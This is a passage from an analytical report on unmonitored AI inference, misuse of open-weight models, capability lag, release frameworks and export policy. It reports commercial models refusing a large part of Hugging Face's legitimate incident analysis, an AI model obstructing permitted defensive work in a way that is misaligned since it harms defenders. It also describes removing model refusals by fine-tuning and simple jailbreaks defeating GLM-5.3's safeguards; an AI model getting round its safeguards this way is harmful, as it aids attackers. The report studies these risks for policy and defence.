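The estimate depends far more on self-hosting on servers than on any other input. With the other inputs at their best guesses, self-hosting would have to reach about 510 trillion tokens a day, nearly three times Doubao's volume, for most tokens to be unmonitored. If the models had 30 billion active weights, this would take about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of the chips running at the end of 2025. With 8 billion active weights, it would take 3%. Self-hosting on this scale is physically possible, but hundreds of large organisations would each have to process more than a trillion tokens a day without much of it appearing in public data.

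The unmonitored share also depends on what the total includes. Someone interested only in requests that people or their software deliberately make might leave out Google's search summaries and similar features. Excluding ByteDance and everything at Google except its APIs raises the unmonitored share to 24%. This is probably closer to what people mean by business use outside China, but it also excludes the Gemini app, which has more than a billion users.

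The unmonitored share may have risen since June. On OpenRouter, the volume of Chinese models grew sevenfold between March and August, according to Sacra. On AI Gateway, open-weight models continued to gain. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If self-hosting and outside hosting had both doubled since June while closed models and developers' own services had grown by a quarter, the unmonitored share would now be about 21%.

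### When is "most inference is unmonitored" true?

| Meaning of "unmonitored" | By tokens | By spending | By computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody but the user screens it or can review it | 15% (2–47%) | 5% (1–15%) | 7% (1–23%) |
| The model's developer can't see it | 26% (8–55%) | 30% (15–55%) | 23% (11–43%) |
| A provider screens it live but keeps no record | 9% (1–28%) | Unknown | Unknown |

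Under the strict meaning in the first row, the claim is false when measured by spending or computing power, and very probably false when measured by tokens. If "unmonitored" means hidden from the developer, the claim is probably false, but the evidence can't rule it out when measured by tokens or spending. Live screening without records covers only a minority of tokens, but its share of spending could be much larger, because the businesses that negotiate ZDR tend to pay by the token, while many ChatGPT and Gemini users pay nothing.

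When someone other than the developer runs an open-weight model, most of the inference is probably unmonitored. About 94 of the 122 trillion tokens a day in that category (77%) are unmonitored. But the share could be as low as 32% if self-hosting is at the low end of its range and most outside hosts screen requests.

The claim is also true if monitoring means a person reads the conversation. Providers' staff normally look only at what software has flagged, so they never see the vast majority of requests, even on the most closely watched services.

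No one can say whether most requests, as opposed to most tokens, are unmonitored. Agents use far more tokens per request than ordinary chats. On AI Gateway, a request to Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens as one to its predecessor, K2.5. A phone that uses a small model to suggest replies might make hundreds of tiny requests a day, and no company publishes a count of them.

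## Does serious misuse happen where monitoring is absent?

People who use AI to make child sexual abuse images seem to prefer models that no provider monitors. For hacking, fraud and terrorism, nobody knows where most misuse happens. Many of the published cases come from monitored services, partly because the providers of those services look for misuse.

### Share of use and share of risk

About 15% of tokens were probably unmonitored in mid-2026, but the unmonitored share of the risk could be much larger or much smaller. The expected harm through any one route is roughly

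N × h × (1 − s).

- N is the number of malicious attempts through that route.
- h is the harm that the model adds to an attempt, compared with what the same person could do with a search engine and ordinary software.
- s is the fraction of that harm that safeguards stop.

Ordinary use doesn't appear in the formula. A billion requests for recipes add nothing to the risk, whoever runs the model.

Suppose 1,000 swindlers use AI to write to people about holiday cottages that don't exist. They choose models in the same proportions as everyone else, so 850 use a monitored service and 150 (15%) run a model themselves. Even a small, old model writes such letters well, so without safeguards either route would add $1,000 of losses per swindler. Providers stop 90% of the harm on their services, and nothing stops the harm from models that swindlers run themselves. (All of these numbers are invented except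 the 15%.) The monitored services account for 850 × $1,000 × 0.1, or $85,000 of losses. The unmonitored models account for $150,000, which is 64% of the harm from 15% of the use.

Now suppose the 1,000 people want to break into a bank's payment system, and only the most capable closed models are much help. A closed model adds an average of $100,000 of harm per attempt, and the best unmonitored model adds $2,000. The monitored services account for $8.5 million of harm and the unmonitored models for $300,000, or about 3%. Even if half of the attackers used unmonitored models, those models would account for only 17%.

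If nothing stops misuse on the unmonitored route, that route carries most of the risk when

(Nᵤ / Nₚ) × (hᵤ / hₚ) > 1 − sₚ,

where u stands for the unmonitored route and p for the route with a provider. With 150 attempts against 850, and providers stopping 90%, the unmonitored model has to add at least 57% as much harm per attempt as the hosted one.

Monitoring can also change the number of attempts on each route. In the cottage example, providers stop 765 swindlers, or 90% of those who use hosted services. If a third of the 765 download a model and carry on, the unmonitored harm rises from $150,000 to $405,000, and the total from $235,000 to $490,000. Monitoring would then prevent only about half of the $1 million in losses expected without it.

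### Cases that Anthropic found on its own service

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation. Those behind them included suspected state-backed groups, criminals, spyware companies and state propaganda institutions.

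One group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic considers its methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. In other cases, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. They also stole API keys for AI services during several break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

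A provider that ends such an operation stops only part of the harm. Suppose attackers planned to use a stolen key for 12 weeks and the provider cuts them off after three. If they would do equal damage each week, s is 75%, but it is lower if they take the most valuable data first. In one of the ShinyHunters breaches, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft in hours.

The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or the Mythos-class models, and it points out that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to do harmful hacking tasks. The safeguards may explain the finding, but there are other plausible reasons. Fable 5 was on sale for only about two months of the period, and Mythos went to a small group of approved organisations. Fable also passes flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8, so an attempt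 that began on Fable could look like misuse of Opus.

Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable and novel, and says they are not typical, so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is. They also exclude any misuse that Anthropic failed to notice.

The cases show that monitoring doesn't drive every serious attacker away. By the last months of the period, criminals could have downloaded a fairly good substitute for Claude. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. Some attackers may not have known this, or may not have wanted to set up a large model on rented servers. Someone with a stolen key also gets Claude at another company's expense.

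### Abuse images made with open models

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit, works to get child sexual abuse material removed from the internet. Its analysts assess material that the public reports and search for more themselves. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 that showed realistic child sexual abuse.

The report describes open-source models as "the tool of choice" for offenders who make this material, because the models run locally and without content moderation. On some dark web forums, users advise one another against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine because they worry that a company could keep records and trace them. Some forums ban anyone who tries to use such services for this purpose. In December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models on one forum, including some that offenders had trained to imitate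 identified victims.

This is the best available evidence that monitoring pushes misuse elsewhere, because the offenders give monitoring as their reason for moving. But it comes mainly from the experience of IWF analysts, and it describes specific communities whose members care a great deal about anonymity. Less careful offenders may behave differently. Analysts also found abuse images on a chatbot service on the ordinary web, and schoolchildren have used "nudify" apps to make fake nude pictures of classmates. The company behind such an app may not check what its users do, even if it can.

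The totals are also hard to interpret. According to *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (IWF, 2026), the 2025 total was 14% higher than the year before, which implies about 7,040 items in 2024. Only 13 of those were videos, compared with 3,443 in 2025, so the number of still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,500. It then rose sharply, to 6,310 images in the first half of 2026 alone, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026).

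It seems unlikely that offenders made a third fewer images in 2025 and then increased production again. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the number of videos IWF records depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The same is presumably true of images. Open-source video models also became much more widely available in 2025, which would help explain the rise in videos.

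Analysts also have to recognise that an image is AI-generated. Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) reports that they label images as AI-generated based on signs such as obvious mistakes. These mistakes become rarer as models improve. Sometimes analysts can tell that an image is synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the scene never happened. They also can't see material that stays on a private device or passes through encrypted messages, so IWF believes the true scale is larger than its figures suggest.

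### Terrorist plots

Tech Against Terrorism, which tested 27 models with requests related to terrorism, also tracks real incidents. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases in which AI gave practical help with a plot or attack. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

That doesn't mean AI caused the deaths, and the total doesn't separate monitored tools from unmonitored ones. Court cases also reflect what people did months or years earlier and leave out everyone who never faced charges.

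The test of the models gives better evidence of what an unmonitored model would do. Two of the 27 models were versions of open-weight models whose refusals other people had deliberately removed. One complied with 89% of the harmful requests and the other with 100%. Across all 27 models, about a third of the responses gave help beyond what an ordinary search would find.

The researchers asked each question once and didn't follow up or try to get round refusals, so a persistent user would probably get more. They tested only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse they had identified. The test gives evidence about h and s in the formula, but not about how many terrorists ask a model for help or which model they choose.

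A small model with its refusals removed is cheap and simple, so terrorists might use one even if, as sceptics argue, they have usually preferred simple, cheap and familiar technology. Sceptics also argue that AI makes terrorists somewhat more efficient without transforming what they can do. A person who runs such a model at home leaves no account or log with a provider, which gives a careful plotter the same reason to use one as the offenders on the dark web forums. But someone who drifts towards violence over months of conversations with a chatbot probably hasn't thought about logs, and will use whatever app is already on their phone.

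### Detection bias

Monitored services produce recorded cases of misuse because someone is looking for them. If a route of access has N malicious users and the chance of detecting each one is d, the record will contain about N × d cases.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 art forgers use a hosted model to invent histories for their paintings, and the provider detects 60 of them. Another 400 use models on their own computers, and the police catch eight. Of the 68 known cases, 88% would involve the hosted model, although 80% of the forgers used unmonitored models.

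Dividing each number of cases by its detection rate would correct this, giving 60 / 0.6 = 100 forgers on the hosted service and 8 / 0.02 = 400 using unmonitored models. But nobody knows the detection rate for unmonitored models. If it were 20% instead of 2%, the same eight cases would mean only 40 forgers, and most of the misuse would have happened on the hosted service.

The same bias affects comparisons between companies. A provider that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds will appear to have more criminal customers than one that keeps no records. Anthropic's long list of cases is therefore not evidence that Claude attracts more misuse than other models.

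Evidence from the dark web may be biased in the opposite direction. Offenders who use a hosted app and never discuss it don't appear in forum conversations about which model to download. So IWF analysts who read those conversations may overestimate how many offenders run their own models.

Even perfect detection would provide little evidence about how often very rare attacks happen. If attackers used AI to make a biological weapon twice a year on average, about one year in seven would still pass without a case.

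### Data that could correct the bias

Researchers could get better data by starting with cases of harm and tracing which model, if any, the offender used. Police forces could, for example, take a random sample of extortion cases and record whether the suspect used a hosted model, a self-hosted one or none. Suppose that in 180 cases involving AI, investigators find that 90 suspects used a hosted model and 30 a self-hosted one, and can't tell for the other 60. The self-hosted share would then be between 17% and 50%. Even that wide range would be more informative than any figure available now. The sample would still leave out criminals whom the police never identify, and those who take the trouble to run their own model may be harder to catch.

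Reports from victims are another source that doesn't depend on providers. Under-18s in Britain can use the Report Remove service to report nude or sexual images of themselves. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* counts 397 reports in 2025 that included at least some imagery the child believed to be fake, and 420 in the first half of 2026. These figures only include cases where the child found out about the image and knew about the service. Few children could say which model someone used, but the police could add this when they find the person responsible.

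Providers could also measure their own detection rates. If a company secretly hired testers to run 50 harmless imitations of criminal operations and its staff noticed 35, the detection rate would be about 70%. If the staff had also detected 14 real cases, that rate would suggest about 20 in total. The true total could be higher, because real criminals may hide better than the testers.

### How far behind open-weight models are

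The other big unknown in the formula is how much harm an unmonitored model adds compared with a hosted one. That depends partly on the capability lag, which is how long open-weight models take to match an ability after a closed model reaches it.

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind, using an index that combines scores on many tests. For each day between January 1 and May 28, 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days since that date, and it averaged four months over the whole period.

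Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If they had simply required a higher score, the average lag would have been six months. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it was released in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind under the stricter rule, though the two models might count as level under the looser one.

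The most recent figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses a different index. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so the figure depends on the date of measurement.

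Open-weight models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity than in general. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models scored 171.

| Measured by | Subject | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
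| Raschka | General ability | December 2026 | 3 months (6 for the best American open-weight model) |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures may understate the real gap. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores. The leading closed developers also have models they haven't released. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and a determined attacker might. AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed by July. The October figure doesn't necessarily mean that the gap has widened again, because Epoch AI used different tests.

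### Harms that need the strongest model

For some harms, such as abuse images and fraudulent letters, open-weight models can already do what the offender wants, so their lag behind closed models makes little difference. The unmonitored share of the risk then depends almost entirely on how many offenders choose open-weight models and how many the providers of closed models stop. A future open-weight model with excellent protections wouldn't change this, since offenders can keep using the copies they have.

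Much ordinary hacking is probably in the same position. The attackers in Anthropic's cases did serious damage without its strongest models. In AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 had, at about $46 per attempt compared with $85. The simulated network had no staff or software responding to the attack, so a well-defended company would be harder to break into.

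Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most cybercrime, and that criminals gain more from a private agent that is reasonably good at many tasks than from a brilliant one that a provider monitors. If that's right, h is already high on the unmonitored route, and tight restrictions on the strongest model protect against only a small part of cybercrime.

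Finding unknown flaws in well-defended software and building working exploits for them did require the strongest model until recently. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, and initially gave it only to trusted defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). By September, these Anthropic researchers had concluded that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks never worked on Claude models with safeguards.

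Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this conclusion, but other evidence supports it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 read security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. It turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, which most criminal gangs could afford.

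AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. How much it helps them depends on the harm. A software company with six months' access to a restricted model can find and fix flaws before criminals get a similar tool, although the Firefox experiment shows that a fix does little good until users install it. Schools have no comparable way to protect their pupils' photographs in that time.

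In biology, it's less clear which model an attacker would need. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks as well as hacking. But a good score on such tasks doesn't mean a model could guide a novice through laboratory work. Some protection also comes from outside the model, such as from companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. Very few people would attempt such an attack, so N is tiny on every route, but h could be so large that one person with an unmonitored model could matter more than the other 99.99% of its users.

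An ability takes longer to reach hardware that people have at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models' performance within a year. If that still holds for hacking, a gaming computer could run a model as capable as Mythos Preview by the spring of 2027, and no server company or other provider would be able to notice.

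## What can be done about models that nobody will monitor?

Before a model's weights are public, the developer can test what other people could modify it to do and decide whether to release it. After release, companies and governments can still make attacks harder to carry out, whichever model the attacker uses.

### Testing a model with its safeguards removed

A developer can better estimate the worst that people could do with a model by removing its refusals, training it in a dangerous subject and giving it tools, as an attacker might, before testing it. Tests of the released version reveal little about that worst case.

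OpenAI used this method before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call it malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. By comparison, the attacker in *Deep Ignorance* could have done a fine-tuning run for less than $100.

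The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions while it used a web browser. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text.

They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The modified gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of the four main biology tests and below it on the other three. It beat the expert score on written questions about the stages of a biological attack, where the released version had scored about zero because it refused to answer. But it fell short of experts at finding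 mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that task.

The hacking training barely helped. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. In simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed a single attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. They note that this many attempts may be feasible for someone searching a copy of a program for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

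OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company released the weights after its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach the High level in either field. Another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

The tests may have underestimated what an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data, used simple software tools, and didn't try training the model on the documents that OpenAI had originally filtered out. But they also didn't fine-tune the competing open-weight models, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had.

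METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method under a nondisclosure agreement (METR, 2025). It made 17 recommendations, limited to what OpenAI could do within 14 working days. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight. METR considers five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented. The other was to set out clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore check how OpenAI tested the model, but not how close the model came to the point at which OpenAI would have withheld it.

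Even so, OpenAI did more than other developers. When Casper and colleagues wrote their survey, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release.

### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, the developer can let a small group test the model on the developer's own servers, then open the service to everyone, and publish the weights only if it has found nothing alarming.

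Z.ai did roughly this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, according to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work there. It let vetted security partners evaluate the model first, then widened access through its API, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave the partners a head start, but GLM-5.3 could still write working Firefox exploits, and simple techniques got past its safeguards.

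A small trial is also unlikely to reveal rare misuse. If one user in 100,000 would try something dangerous, a trial with 1,000 ordinary users has only a 1% chance of including such a person. The chance is even smaller if the users are vetted. A trial can show what a model does when competent people test it rigorously, but the developer has to imagine what a malicious stranger would want from it.

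Casper and colleagues discuss several ways to give users part of a model while the developer keeps some control:

- In split deployment, the user's computer runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest. Each new token needs a trip between the two. If a trip takes 50 milliseconds, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 50 seconds longer. Attackers might also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and nobody knows how many a developer would have to hold back to prevent this.
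- In hardware locking, the weights run only on particular secure chips. This requires specialised equipment that many developers and users don't have.
- With homomorphic encryption, the user gets encrypted weights, and only the developer can put requests into the form that the encrypted model accepts. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights. Kimi K3 has more than 28,000 times as many.

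None of these is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because the user can't run the whole model independently. They might be useful as a temporary stage, but they take away much of what attracts people to open weights, such as working offline and not depending on the developer.

### When to withhold the weights

Tests and trials only reduce risk if some results would stop the release. Tse and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, sorts models into three zones:

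| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions that someone has maliciously modified | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with safeguards from the developer and from the sites that host the model | Release in stages, restrict access to approved users, or offer only a hosted service while evaluating the weights |
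| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a "red line" in a field such as hacking or biological threats | Suspend the release |

The framework calls for developers to assess the worst case by tampering with the model in many ways, including fine-tuning it, compressing it and merging it with other models. Auditors should have full access to the weights. Developers should also compare the model with tools people can already get, and retest it after any important change to its training or its tools.

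The limits should be stricter for open-weight models than for closed ones. A closed model with a certain skill in hacking might be acceptable because its provider can screen requests and close accounts. With open weights, those protections are missing and more people can modify the model, so the same skill could put it over the limit. The framework gives no numerical limits. Developers are to consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what it can do, and weigh these against how well society could cope.

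That last factor complicates an open-weight release. A country whose DNA suppliers screen every order can tolerate a more capable biology model than one whose suppliers don't. But the weights will reach both, so a careful developer would have to plan for the less prepared country.

Tse and colleagues also want evaluation effort to depend on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model beyond the closed frontier would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below it would need only simplified evaluation. This saves small developers a lot of work, but it could become too lenient as the frontier advances. An open-weight model can be well behind the best closed model of its day and still do what only a restricted model could do a year earlier.

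Comparing each new model with existing ones has a similar weakness, as Wallace and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both acknowledge. If every open-weight release is only 5% more capable than the one before, each developer can reasonably conclude that its own release adds little risk. But after ten releases, the best open-weight model is 63% more capable than at the start. A developer therefore needs an absolute limit as well.

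The framework is voluntary, and Z.ai, which helped write it, earns part of its income from open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If ten developers each had a dangerous model and each independently had a 90% chance of withholding it, the chance that all ten would withhold theirs is only about 35%.

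### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act doesn't forbid publishing model weights. It exempts developers of free, openly licensed models from some documentation duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. As passed in 2024, the Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, so a model like Kimi K3, with 104 billion active weights, would exceed that threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, and many large models are trained on more.

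The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk, including open models, to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Tse and colleagues attribute these duties instead to the EU's Code of Practice, which Özcan and colleagues describe as a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. For open-weight models, the Code emphasizes safeguards before release, on the grounds that developers can't easily monitor misuse afterwards.

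Someone who modifies a model can also become responsible for it under EU rules if the changes significantly alter its capabilities or its systemic risk. That could affect a company that adapts a model for sale, but it won't deter an anonymous person who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result.

The United States relies on developers' cooperation. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that, under the order, the government develops a classified test of models' hacking abilities and uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government early access to those models.

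*Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) reprints clauses that give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", whom the government and the developer select together. Those partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order sets no waiting period between their access and public release, though many accounts describe the government's access as lasting for 30 days before public release.

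The order also rules out using it to create a compulsory licensing system, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that this covers publishing models as well as developing them. The detailed framework that followed isn't public, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that, according to the framework itself, nothing in it restricts open models after release. A source told Axios that the arrangement depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, which Chinese developers have little reason to seek. Because the government's test is about hacking, a model that is dangerous only in biology might not be covered.

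The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The government can apply pressure outside the framework, as it did with the June 12 export-control order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the order as the first American use of export controls against a model instead of chips. According to the Harvard Law Review, it remains unsettled whether answering a foreigner's request counts as an export.

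Export controls can do very little about weights that are already public. In January 2025, the Commerce Department introduced a licence requirement for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but according to the law firm King & Spalding, it applied only to closed models. Tech Policy Press reports that the department isn't enforcing the requirement, and that open-weight models were left out because nobody can contain their distribution after publication. The day after the order to Anthropic, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and use it.

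*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate. A government that restricts chip sales can slow the training of the next large model and make it harder to run one that needs 16 data-centre chips, but it can't do much about a model that fits on a laptop.

### The dispute over open weights

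A public argument broke out in July 2026 over reports that American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, urges the government not to restrict open models prematurely.

Reports of who signed the letter differ because companies kept joining. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* names Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir among the first signatories and reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies on August 2. Microsoft announced more than 270 a day later, and its list includes OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

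The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers can't control a model after release and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models aren't safe by default either. Closed models can be stolen, they can fail in ways that outsiders don't notice, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open models, many researchers can look for flaws and develop safeguards, and defenders can use tools as good as their attackers'. The signatories compare this to open-source software, which became more secure because many people could inspect it.

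The comparison with open-source software is imperfect. When someone finds a flaw in the software, its maintainers can correct the code responsible, and users want the correction. Researchers who find that a model will help with a biological attack have no faulty line of code to correct, and an attacker has good reason to keep the uncorrected version.

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic three days after the letter. He opposes a ban and says Anthropic has never advocated one. Stopping American businesses from using open models wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

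They disagree about whether openness makes people safer. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine takes a long time to develop, make and distribute. Amodei wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would have to be global to work, and Amodei believes China might cooperate because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

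The letter also supports rigorous evaluation, but it calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That principle is reasonable for a hosted service, whose provider can react to the first bad case, but poor for weights that nobody can recall. By the time someone demonstrates the harm, the weights needed to repeat it are on thousands of computers.

Mandatory testing wouldn't settle the whole dispute, though. A test can show that a model designs working exploits or helps a novice in the laboratory. But whether defenders or attackers gain more also depends on how quickly companies install updates and how long a vaccine takes, which no test of the model measures. Amodei's statement also doesn't specify what test result should stop a release.

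Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would lose business to good free ones. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains from every new model people want to run. But OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though they also sell mostly closed models, so commercial interest doesn't explain every position.

### When closed models refuse to help a defender

The attack on Hugging Face earlier that month is the best evidence for the letter's point about defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that safeguards on commercial models blocked the company's analysis of the attack, so its staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead. The model helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, and the passwords and keys in the records never left the company.

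Fortune (2026) identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and quotes Hugging Face's later report that they refused "a large part of that work", so they didn't refuse all of it. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with analyzing the intrusion after other AI-assisted software had detected it.

The case is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct a defender when the defender most needs help. It is weaker evidence that dangerous abilities should be open to everyone, because a provider could also solve the problem by approving defenders in advance, as Anthropic has since begun to do. Advance approval helps only defenders who apply before they are attacked, and they would still have to send sensitive records to another company. Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models and signed the letter, wrote that the incident was not an argument against safety measures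 on hosted models. It advises companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before they need it.

### Early access for defenders

A provider's safeguards reduce harm only on its own service, while a defence outside the model can reduce the harm from every attempt. In the earlier example of holiday-cottage fraud, swindlers caused $235,000 of losses, of which $85,000 came through monitored services. Perfect monitoring would prevent at most that $85,000. If banks made each swindle half as profitable, they would prevent $117,500, whichever models the swindlers used.

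In cybersecurity, defenders can use the months when only they have a new ability, as they did with Mythos Preview. Early access under the June executive order is supposed to work the same way.

But a known vulnerability isn't necessarily fixed. Suppose defenders report 10,000 flaws over 120 days, and the software's maintainers can repair 60 a day. If a similar model becomes public at the end of that period, 2,800 flaws are still open. Funding maintainers, or giving them AI tools that write and test repairs, might then do more good than another month of searching.

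Early access also helps only those who get it. A large bank or cloud company is an obvious partner, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program is easier to overlook. Giving more of them access would help protect them, but it would also give criminals more accounts to steal.

### Faster patching

After a software company publishes a security update, attackers can compare the old and new versions, find the flaw it fixed, and attack anyone who hasn't updated. AI makes that comparison faster.

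Suppose a million computers need an update, and half of those still unprotected install it every d days. If attackers have a working exploit t days after the update comes out, the share of computers still open to attack is

2^(−t/d).

With d = 10 and t = 20, a quarter of the computers are still unprotected when the attacks begin. If AI cuts t to one day, 93% are. Adding up every day that each computer remains exposed gives 3.6 million computer-days in the first case and 13.5 million in the second. To get back to 3.6 million, d would have to fall from ten days to about three. (All of these numbers are invented.)

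Even installing updates immediately isn't always enough. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 worked from repairs in the browser's public code before users could install them. Developers of such software would have to shorten the gap between publishing a repair and delivering it, which would leave less time to check that the update doesn't break something.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the June order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. CISA must also issue binding directives to speed up the defence of civilian government systems, but these don't apply to private companies or people at home. Many older devices, such as cheap routers and some hospital equipment, no longer get updates, so their owners have to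 replace them or disconnect them from the internet.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

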